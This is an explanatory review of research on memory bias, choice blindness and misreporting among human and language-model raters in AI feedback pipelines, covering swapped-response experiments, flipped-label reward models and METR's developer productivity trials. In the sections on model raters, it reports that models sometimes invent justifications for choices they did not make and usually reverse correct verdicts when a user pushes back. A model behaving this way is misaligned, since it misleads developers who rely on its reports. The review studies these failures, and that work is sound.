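| Fact distortion | Remembers A as running in 2 seconds when it took 4 | Promising, but only two papers |
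| False memory | Remembers A as having instructions that neither patch had | Weak and indirect |
| Selective forgetting | Forgets a bug in A but remembers one in B | Weak |

All nine papers on misattribution found it, though Mather was an author of four of them. Much less is known about how people recall the options without a list. The only free-recall study that Lind and colleagues could assess tested 265 people and found no bias. One study found more bias when options were closely matched than when they differed clearly in appeal, but only after a "long" delay of unspecified length. If that result holds, it matters for AI feedback, because two responses from the same model are often similar in quality.

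### What this could mean for AI raters

None of these experiments tested people who rate AI outputs, so applying their results to raters is an inference. Raters have an advantage over the students because the responses they compared are usually still on file, but they can still misremember those responses if they answer from memory.

A rater who prefers response A might write a comment at the end of the shift that praises A for citing a source that only B cited. The preference label may still be right, but a developer who reads the comment to find out why A won will draw the wrong conclusion. Writing a comment resembles free recall, where the evidence for the bias is weakest. Answering a question such as "Which response cited its sources?" when the text is no longer on the screen is closer to the experiments in which the bias appeared.

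When raters review a past comparison, the label "you preferred A" reminds them of their choice. If a software fault has swapped the two responses, the rater may well remember good points in the wrong one and defend it, much as people do in choice blindness experiments. It is safer to show both responses again without the label and have the rater point to the passages that matter. This gives a better account of the responses, although it can't show which passages influenced the original choice.

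The bias could do the most damage when a team asks its raters to help revise the guidelines. Suppose raters have been choosing longer answers because they look thorough. When the team asks what the better answers had in common, the raters may remember the longer ones as more accurate and better sourced than they were. The team then writes a sensible guideline that rewards accuracy and sources, but doesn't learn that it also needed to warn raters about length. Checking a sample of the stored responses would show whether the preferred answers had those qualities.

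### Language models that favor their own choices

Developers also use language models as raters. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a version of Henkel and Mather's task. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs, with ten features per option, and later in the same conversation had to match features to options. Most models matched positive features more accurately for options they had chosen than for options they had rejected. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. OpenAI's GPT models also tended to attribute negative features to the chosen option, which isn't choice-supportive.

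The models' errors differ in kind from the students' because the models still had the full text in their input and failed to use it correctly, while the students no longer had the descriptions and had to fill gaps in their memories. Zhuang and colleagues therefore call the models' errors contextual hallucination. Showing the options again should help a human rater, but it would give a model no new information.

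The researchers therefore added a task that does not depend on memory and ran it on 19 models. One AI agent chose between two candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral features. A second agent was told which candidate had won and explained what the neutral features meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 for unfavorable to 5 for favorable. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral features in neutral or flattering terms, and every model described the rejected candidate's negatively. In a parallel test, explanations from 284 people averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected, a stronger bias than many of the models showed.

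When the researchers changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the instructions, the gap between chosen and rejected options grew from 3.9 points to 5.8. As with the students' assigned options, what the model had been told about the choice seemed to matter. The scores came from another model, GPT-4o, which may have biases of its own, although three of the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand.

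Later that year, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, two of them newer, on both kinds of task. The memory gap below is the difference in accuracy between positive features of chosen and rejected options. The evaluation gap is the difference in how favorably the model described their neutral features.

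| Model | Memory gap (percentage points) | Evaluation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.1 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.7 | 5.37 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest memory gap and the largest evaluation gap. A model can therefore match features to options fairly evenly and still describe them in a way that favors its choice. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how large either gap is in the models developers use now.

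Zhuang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training the models on 2,500 examples that separated the facts about an option from whether it had been chosen. In GPT-4o-mini, the evaluation gap fell from 4.30 to 0.23. The memory gap nearly closed too, but partly because accuracy on chosen options fell from 66.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy on rejected options rose from 34.0% to 53.4%. A developer who looks only at the gap could conclude that the model has good recall, even though it is still wrong about half the time on both kinds of option.

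In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) use "choice-supportive bias" differently, to mean a model's tendency to stick with its answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it answer again, usually after advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice. A developer who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore leave the first verdict out of the prompt.

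## Annotators who defend a response they did not choose

Henkel and Mather's students accepted false reminders a week after choosing, but people can also accept a false account of a choice they made seconds earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. In some of the 15 rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

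Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness, meaning that people fail to notice when the option presented as their choice is not the one they chose.

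Most participants explained the choice they had not made. Independent judges scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ between swapped and real choices. Some explanations fit only the face in the participant's hand, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blond woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. A confident, detailed explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone made the choice they are explaining.

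### Can raters report their reasons?

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to resume a line of research that had lapsed. That research began with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they judged as they did, they think of a plausible cause and report it. They are right if that was the real cause, but they have inferred it, much as an onlooker would.

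In their best-known study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Two of their other experiments are closer to what raters do. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. A rater might similarly say they preferred a response because of its citations when the citations had not influenced their preference.

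In the other experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were the same in both versions. They said these traits had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact disliking him had made the traits seem irritating. A rater who dislikes a response's tone and also marks it down for clarity may comment that poor clarity was the reason for the low overall score.

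Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that their data don't hold up after allowing for participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can be fairly tested only on the process.

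The best evidence that people can accurately report what drove their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, about movies. Participants also described their own decisions better than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from what they had done. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were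 still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

The reliability of a rater's reasons may therefore depend on the feedback form. In the study of homes, participants saw a list of attributes and described a policy they had followed over 100 choices. Similarly, a rater who has scored hundreds of responses for accuracy, clarity and length can probably say which of these matters most to them. Asking a rater in a comment box why one response beat another is more like the question about the stockings. Developers who use such comments to write guidelines or train models should treat them as opinions about the response, not as records of how the rater decided.

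### The effect on later choices

Accepting a swapped choice can change what a person chooses next. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. When people had received the face they chose, they picked it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original choice again only 56.6% of the time. The researchers swapped pairs at random and included the swaps that people noticed in these figures, so weak preferences alone cannot explain the difference.

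When people had noticed the swap, they kept their original choice 82.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% when they hadn't. This comparison is less reliable, because someone with a weak preference may be more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the second time.

Another possible explanation is that people come to like a face by looking at it for longer. In a second experiment, 20 people held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and 78.3% of their later choices matched the original ones. In another group of 20, about 61% of later choices matched after a swap. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that people changed their preference partly because they believed they had already chosen that face.

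Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, traced the change to source memory. They ran a computer version of the task with 37 students and tested the students' memory about 15 minutes later. The students recognized faces equally well whether or not they had missed a swap. They correctly remembered whether they had originally chosen a face 78.1% of the time when there had been no swap, 72.6% when they had noticed a swap, and only 43.6% when they had missed one, which is worse than guessing.

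An experiment on eyewitness memory more closely resembles a review conversation. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. The researchers secretly changed three of each person's answers, using stickers hidden in the questionnaire, then asked for explanations. A witness who had said that the kidnapper wore no glasses might have to explain having said that he did. Most people who accepted a changed answer later remembered the film that way, while few in the control condition changed their account. The effect doesn't always appear. Stille and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which witnesses picked suspects from photographs and the researchers swapped their choices. Only two of 37 witnesses picked differently a day later, and neither picked the swapped-in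 suspect.

### 200 swaps among AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, extended research on choice blindness to AI feedback. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After the rater clicked on the better response, both disappeared. On half the trials, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the response the rater had rejected.

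Annotators pointed out the mistake in only 18 of the 200 comments on swapped responses, so by this measure 91% of the swaps went undetected. The other comments did not differ from those on genuine choices in length or writing time, so a supervisor could not have used either to identify them.

Wu then used language models to sort the comments by which response they described, and checked the results by hand. Wu did not tell the models which comments had already counted as detections.

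| Category | Comments | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9%) | Points out the swap | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall | 69 (34.5%) | Describes the response the rater chose | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| Accepted | 42 (21%) | Describes the swapped response | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped response had |
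| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Could describe either response | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu illustrates the "accepted" category with a question about why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people may have transferred the association to Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this as "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness, which was not in the response they had chosen.

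This is the clearest form of retrospective rationalization, because the rater's reason comes from text they had passed over. Only the 42 accepted comments show it. In the 69 recall comments, raters defend the response they actually chose. Some may have noticed the swap and ignored it, while others may have had a reason ready and typed it without reading the page. We can learn little from the 71 generic comments about what the rater noticed, since a rater in a hurry might write the same about any response. So raters did not object in 91% of the swaps, but there is evidence that they adopted the wrong response as their own in only 21%.

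### Did they really miss the swaps?

The detection rate is low partly because the rule for counting a detection was strict. Two language models classified the comments, and a comment counted as a detection only if it explicitly said that the response was not the one the rater had picked. A rater who called the swapped response poor, without mentioning a mix-up, counted as having missed the swap. The two models' agreement on every comment shows only that the rule is easy to apply. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule in its experiments, which also counted clear references to the original choice. If all of Wu's recall comments met that standard, the detection rate would rise from 9% to 43.5%.

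Grassi and colleagues also asked whether people notice swaps and say nothing. They tested 41 people with color photographs and 23 with black-and-white faces, swapping eight choices per person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps in the first experiment and 60% in the second. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Across both experiments, participants identified 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. Pupil widening, a common sign of surprise, was also greater after swaps, including unreported ones, than after ordinary trials.

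Many participants gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and nine of the ten people who never objected in the first experiment thought that the wrong pictures were part of the study. One participant said, "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway.

The results behind the 65.5% figure differed widely between experiments. People later identified 83% of the unreported swaps among color photographs but only 29% among faces. Hindsight may also have inflated people's claims to have noticed. In the face experiment, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers explained them, but afterwards all 22 who answered said they had noticed. Someone who has just learned about the trick may see an unappealing picture on the sheet, work out that it must have been a swap, and believe they knew at the time. Grassi and colleagues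 accept that such inference may have influenced the answers.

Nine of Wu's raters never objected to a swap but described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task, which is some direct evidence that raters can notice a swap without saying so. Another eleven objected to at least one swap. Wu argues that developers need not distinguish raters who notice and say nothing from raters who miss the swap, since both leave the same data. That holds for the comment, but perhaps not for later labels. In the 2013 face experiment, people who had noticed a swap usually went back to their original choice when they saw the pair again, and a rater who noticed and stayed quiet might do the same. The remedies also differ, because a button marked "this is not what I chose" would help only raters who noticed the swap.

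Politeness toward the experimenter could explain why some people didn't report the swaps. Johansson and colleagues considered whether participants might have noticed the swaps, kept quiet and then changed their later choices to please the researchers. They thought this unlikely, partly because people changed their choices less after swaps they had reported. Wu's raters had no experimenter sitting opposite them, which makes politeness less likely. But Wu admitted only people whose earlier work had an approval rate of at least 95%, and workers who want to protect their rating may hesitate to tell a client that the page is wrong.

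Some raters may not have cared which response was better. Raters' choices agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would have given about 50%. Wu compares this with the 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and raters, so many of the pairs were probably close in quality. A rater with no preference has no reason to object to a swap. The experiment did not measure how strong raters' preferences were, so its results can't distinguish indifference from choice blindness.

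The sample was also small. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for undetected swaps, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent. Only 11 people made all 18 detections, so the true uncertainty is larger. Detection rates vary widely with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed about 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. As Wu acknowledges, professional rating tools often keep both responses on the screen, which would make swaps easier to spot. The experiment shows that raters can miss swaps between AI responses, but its 91% miss rate is a poor estimate for professional raters.

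### Telling a model it chose the other answer

If people miss such errors, a developer might use language models as raters instead. Wu tested 15 models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked one response from each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to explain why.

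Nine models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu gives an example from a pilot test with DeepSeek-V3, which caught 99 of 100 false statements. In the one case it missed, the model had chosen response B because it steered the conversation toward practical steps. When told it had preferred A, the model praised A for staying focused and said B went off on a confusing tangent.

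Wu then repeated the test with the models giving only their choice and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models. Six still caught nearly every false statement, and one did better without its reasons. Wu suggests that some models catch the false statement by comparing it with the reasons they have just written, while others go back to the responses. As in Zhuang and colleagues' memory task, the models still had the correct answer in the conversation. Developers who use model raters should at least keep the reasons with the verdict.

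In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a programming error had also given them a false statement about their choice. Giving in here is closer to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It is not choice blindness, because the message did not mislead the models about what they had chosen. Giving in to such pressure may be the larger problem for a feedback system, because a reviewer who adds an opinion when asking a model to check its verdict could reverse most of the model's labels.

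Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more readily when their preference was weak. But Wu called a preference strong if the model had picked the same response as the dataset's human raters, and weak if it had not. This does not measure how sure the model was, because a model can disagree with people and still be sure of its choice. Some evidence from people supports the idea more directly. Grassi and colleagues' participants reported fewer swaps when they had been less confident in their choices, and *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident but false explanations to decisions with weak internal support.

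### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu's third experiment tested how much wrong preference labels harm a reward model. Wu took the 160,800 comparisons in the HH-RLHF training set, flipped a chosen share of the labels at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on the result: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

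One measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. These flips added to errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15%. Gemma, the larger model, tolerated more flips, but two models of different designs are too few to show that size was the reason. Commercial reward models are usually several times larger than either.

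With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and the drop was small because this doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. But the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels about which response was better in about 11% of the test pairs. Some of this disagreement would probably have happened anyway, because two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

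Flipping labels on close calls did more harm than flipping them on clear cases. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins (close calls) or those with the largest (clear cases). Flipping the close calls changed DeBERTa's preferences on 40% of test pairs, while flipping the clear cases changed them on 23%. Flipping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, changed them on 44%. If raters are most likely to accept a swap when they have no strong preference, tests that flip labels at random would underestimate the damage. The result is surprising, though, because a wrong label on a clear case should also mislead a model badly. Wu does not specify which model supplied the margins, so other researchers should repeat the test before relying on it.

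Wu also ran a best-of-N test, using the reward models to select responses, because a smaller margin does not necessarily lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. Picking with a reward model trained on the original labels improved the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and at 50% picking by reward was no better than picking at random. Meanwhile, the flipped-label models' own scores for their picks kept rising.

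Some of this follows from the design. Labels flipped at a rate of 50% are pure noise, so the gain had to disappear. The highest of 64 scores will tend to exceed the highest of two whatever the scores measure, so even a useless reward model appears to find better responses as the number of candidates grows. The judge was also a reward model trained on the same data, so the test measures how far the damaged models departed from the undamaged one. No person checked whether the responses were worse. The practical warning still holds, because a developer who looks only at the reward model's own scores would not see the damage.

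### From a swapped page to a wrong label

Wu presents the three experiments as stages of one problem, but the errors in the third did not come from the first. In the first experiment, the software recorded each rater's choice correctly. The swap appeared only on the next page, and nobody asked the rater to confirm the choice or make it again, so no stored labels changed. The rater who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer, for example, left a correct label with a misleading comment. Wu chose the shares of labels to flip in the third experiment, and none of the experiments measured how many stored labels choice blindness changes.

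For choice blindness to corrupt a label, something must show the rater the wrong choice, the rater must accept it, and the system must save the result. The share of labels affected is then roughly

$$\text{share flipped} = P(\text{wrong choice shown}) \times P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{saved over the original})$$

If raters accept 91% of wrong choices and the system saves them all, the system would have to show raters the wrong choice for about 18% of all comparisons to flip 16.3% of the labels, the point at which DeBERTa's margin halved. A system that reviews 5% of the labels and shows the wrong choice in 2% of those reviews would flip fewer than one label in a thousand. Large errors therefore require a widespread fault. Wu mentions one in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where fixing a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. That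 bug didn't involve anyone's memory, but if a similar fault affected human ratings, asking raters whether the labels looked right might not expose it.

This could happen on a confirmation page. If the tool saves a rating only after the rater approves a summary, and the summary shows the wrong response, the first stored label will be wrong. It could also happen during a later review. A reviewer who opens the wrong version of a file might ask a rater to defend a choice they never made, then replace the correct label because the defense was fluent.

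If a team shows a rater the wrong response as their choice and later asks them to relabel the same pair, the mix-up could change the new label even if the second page is correct. In the 2013 experiment, people departed from their original choice about 37 percentage points more often after a swap. If raters of AI responses behaved the same way, a team would have to show the wrong choice and then relabel about 44% of its comparisons to flip an extra 16.3% of the labels. Fewer mix-ups could still matter if they were concentrated in one topic or among close calls. The experiment tested only faces that people had already seen, so it is less clear whether accepting a swap would affect a rater's choices between new responses.

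Raters may also reject a correct record of their choice. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. A rater who remembers clicking on the left might similarly reject a correct record if the review page shows the chosen response on the right. Reviewers therefore can't treat either an objection or silence as proof of whether a record is correct.

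Discussion between raters can change both a label and the memory of it, even when no one has swapped the responses. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, small groups of students who agreed with one another discussed the issue with a student secretly working for the researchers, who argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had favored busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked against the first questionnaire. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along, while students who had not joined a discussion recalled their opinions accurately. AI raters who meet to settle a disagreement could likewise change their opinions and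 then forget that they had disagreed.

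## AI users who misreport afterwards what the AI did

People who work with an AI can also misreport how much it helped them. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

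Most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that have long since been replaced, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools. But it still matters for AI feedback that the same people gave two accounts of the same work and only one was right.

### Two accounts of the same work

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, from an open-source project they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. After each one, the developer wrote down how much active work it had taken.

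The 19% comes from these notes, so it is also a self-report, although people often describe the trial as a comparison of developers' impressions with stopwatch times. The researchers checked the notes against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the notes. If the developers had biased their notes in favor of AI, the slowdown would have been clearly larger in the recordings than in the notes. The recordings also offer some protection against notes filled in late, a familiar problem with patients' diaries in medical trials.

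The developers gave their inaccurate account in an exit survey, which asked how much AI had changed the time they needed. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no change and 0.5 meant twice as slow. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task.

The final question was much harder than the earlier ones, which only required a developer to remember how long one recent task took. To estimate how much time AI had saved, the developer had to look back over about 15 tasks of different lengths and imagine how long about half of them would have taken without AI.

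### How the trial exposed the error

No developer did the same task both ways, so nobody could see what AI had saved or cost on any single task. Random assignment gets around this because it makes the two sets of tasks similar on average. The researchers could then compare average times:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time without AI}} - 1$$

This simple ratio gave a slowdown of 34%. By chance, however, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The developers had predicted that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Because the developers had made these predictions before the coin flip, the researchers could use them to adjust for difficulty:

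$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time a task took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $F_i$ is the predicted time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The slowdown is $e^{\beta} - 1$, which came to 19%.

The developers misjudged only the overall effect of using AI. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since they were not slowed down on the third of tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings. Raters asked to sum up their experience with an AI may likewise give a sensible ranking of what it does well and badly but a misleading overall verdict.

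### Did anyone's memory change?

The wrong estimate of 20% does not show that the developers misremembered anything. Hindsight bias doesn't explain it, because they had not learned the trial's result and the exit survey did not require them to recall an earlier judgment. The exit interview outline did include a question about what effect they had expected before the study. Comparing their answers with the saved predictions would have tested their recall.

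At least three explanations involve no change of memory. One is that the developers never noticed the slowdown. With about eight tasks of each kind, all of different lengths, a 19% difference is hard to notice. The developers were free to stop using AI whenever it got in the way, but in the recordings they used it on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. They did notice some individual delays. One developer reported having "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before doing it by hand. Such episodes may have seemed like exceptions, or the developers may have forgotten some of them by the time of the survey.

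The developers may also have anchored on their predictions, which means starting from a number already in mind and adjusting it too little. Their final estimate of 20% is close to their original prediction of 24%. But the two figures would also be close if the developers had forgotten their predictions and still believed that AI saves time. Many people believed this then, including economists and machine learning experts who took no part in the work and predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

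Or the developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they benefited from it in some way, even if it didn't save them time.

The trial's records show that the error arose in the summary, not in the notes on each task, but they can't show which explanation is right. Testing each explanation would require a further comparison.

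| Explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Never noticed the slowdown | Asking after each task how much time AI saved |
| Anchored on the prediction | Adding a group that makes no predictions |
| Mistook less effort for less time | Comparing effort ratings with estimated savings |
| Noticed, then misremembered | Asking after each task, then asking people to recall those answers at the end |

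METR already has part of what the third test requires, because the developers rated their effort on every task from 1 to 5.

Some evidence from other studies favors the first explanation. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks such as adding numbers or summarizing a paragraph. One group only predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, with or without a chatbot. The first group predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. The first group had not done the tasks and so had no experience of them to misremember, which suggests that people can have mistaken beliefs about AI and time before memory plays a role.

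Using AI did not correct the belief. In another experiment, people did two tasks with or without the chatbot, then two easy ones for which they could choose whether to use it. Most agreed that the easy tasks were faster without AI, but those who had started with the chatbot agreed slightly less. They had made no numerical prediction that could anchor their answers, and they had finished the work only moments before.

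The evidence on effort is mixed. When the researchers assigned people to use the chatbot or not, using it lowered the average effort rating from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale but barely changed how long people took. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in a related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, that people confuse saving effort with saving time. But when people could choose, those who used the chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. Starting with the chatbot also changed people's beliefs about time without measurably changing their beliefs about effort. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of software engineers who use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, satisfaction correlated only weakly (0.34) with the time they said it saved. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only half an hour a week,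 so liking the tool did not lead these engineers, at least, to report a large time saving.

People's estimates can also be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which programmers completed a small, self-contained task 56% faster with Copilot but estimated a gain of about 35%. The measured effects in the two trials differed by about 75 percentage points, while the participants' estimates differed by only about 15. Perhaps both groups reported what they thought AI tools generally do, adjusted slightly for their own experience. Two trials with different tasks and questions are weak evidence, but the pattern fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own judgments.

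Developers can avoid part of this problem by not asking raters for summaries. A team that wants to know how often an AI coding assistant misled its raters last month can count the cases in the ratings they saved at the time.

### When the task records become unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping. The returning developers worked an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower), so both intervals included the possibility of no effect.

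METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most eager AI users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

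In the first trial, the notes on individual tasks had exposed the error in the final estimates, but these notes had since become less trustworthy too. Some developers now let an AI agent work on one task while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken them. A record made at the time is better than a later summary only if people can observe what they are recording.

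The developers' predictions were still somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

### Recalling a gain from a year ago

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, and published the results in May. The survey asked how much more valuable AI made their work, not how much faster. An engineer might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart adds little value if hardly anyone needed it. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

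The survey's figure of 1.3 is a recollection from a year later. METR points out that it roughly matches the gain of about 32% that developers in its first trial believed they were getting around March 2025. This is some evidence that people remember what they used to believe, although the two groups were different and only one was judging speed. But the developers in the trial were wrong about their gain, so if the people in the survey held the same belief at the time, they could remember it perfectly and still report a gain that never happened.

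They could also have arrived at 1.3 without remembering anything. Someone who has forgotten how valuable AI was to them a year ago can start from today's twofold gain and lower it to account for a year of progress. They would then be reconstructing the past from present knowledge, as Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer describe in their account of hindsight bias.

METR tried to test the answers by asking about the current gain in several ways. For example, respondents estimated how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The answers to the different questions correlated moderately, with medians from 1.4 to 2, and METR removed only 10 of 359 people for inconsistent or careless answers.

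Asking the same question in different versions can catch people who type numbers at random, but not people who are sincerely mistaken, because a person who overestimates what AI contributes will do so in every version. A rater who gave a patch a 60% chance of working and now remembers giving it 45% will also say that it seemed more likely to fail than to work, so the two answers will agree. METR says it has few ways to test whether people's perceptions are right.

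One of METR's checks could favor a mistaken account. METR treated reporting a larger gain for 2025 than for the present as a possible sign of poor data. Such a drop is unlikely, but it could be real for someone who has changed jobs. METR removed so few people that the rule can hardly have affected the medians.

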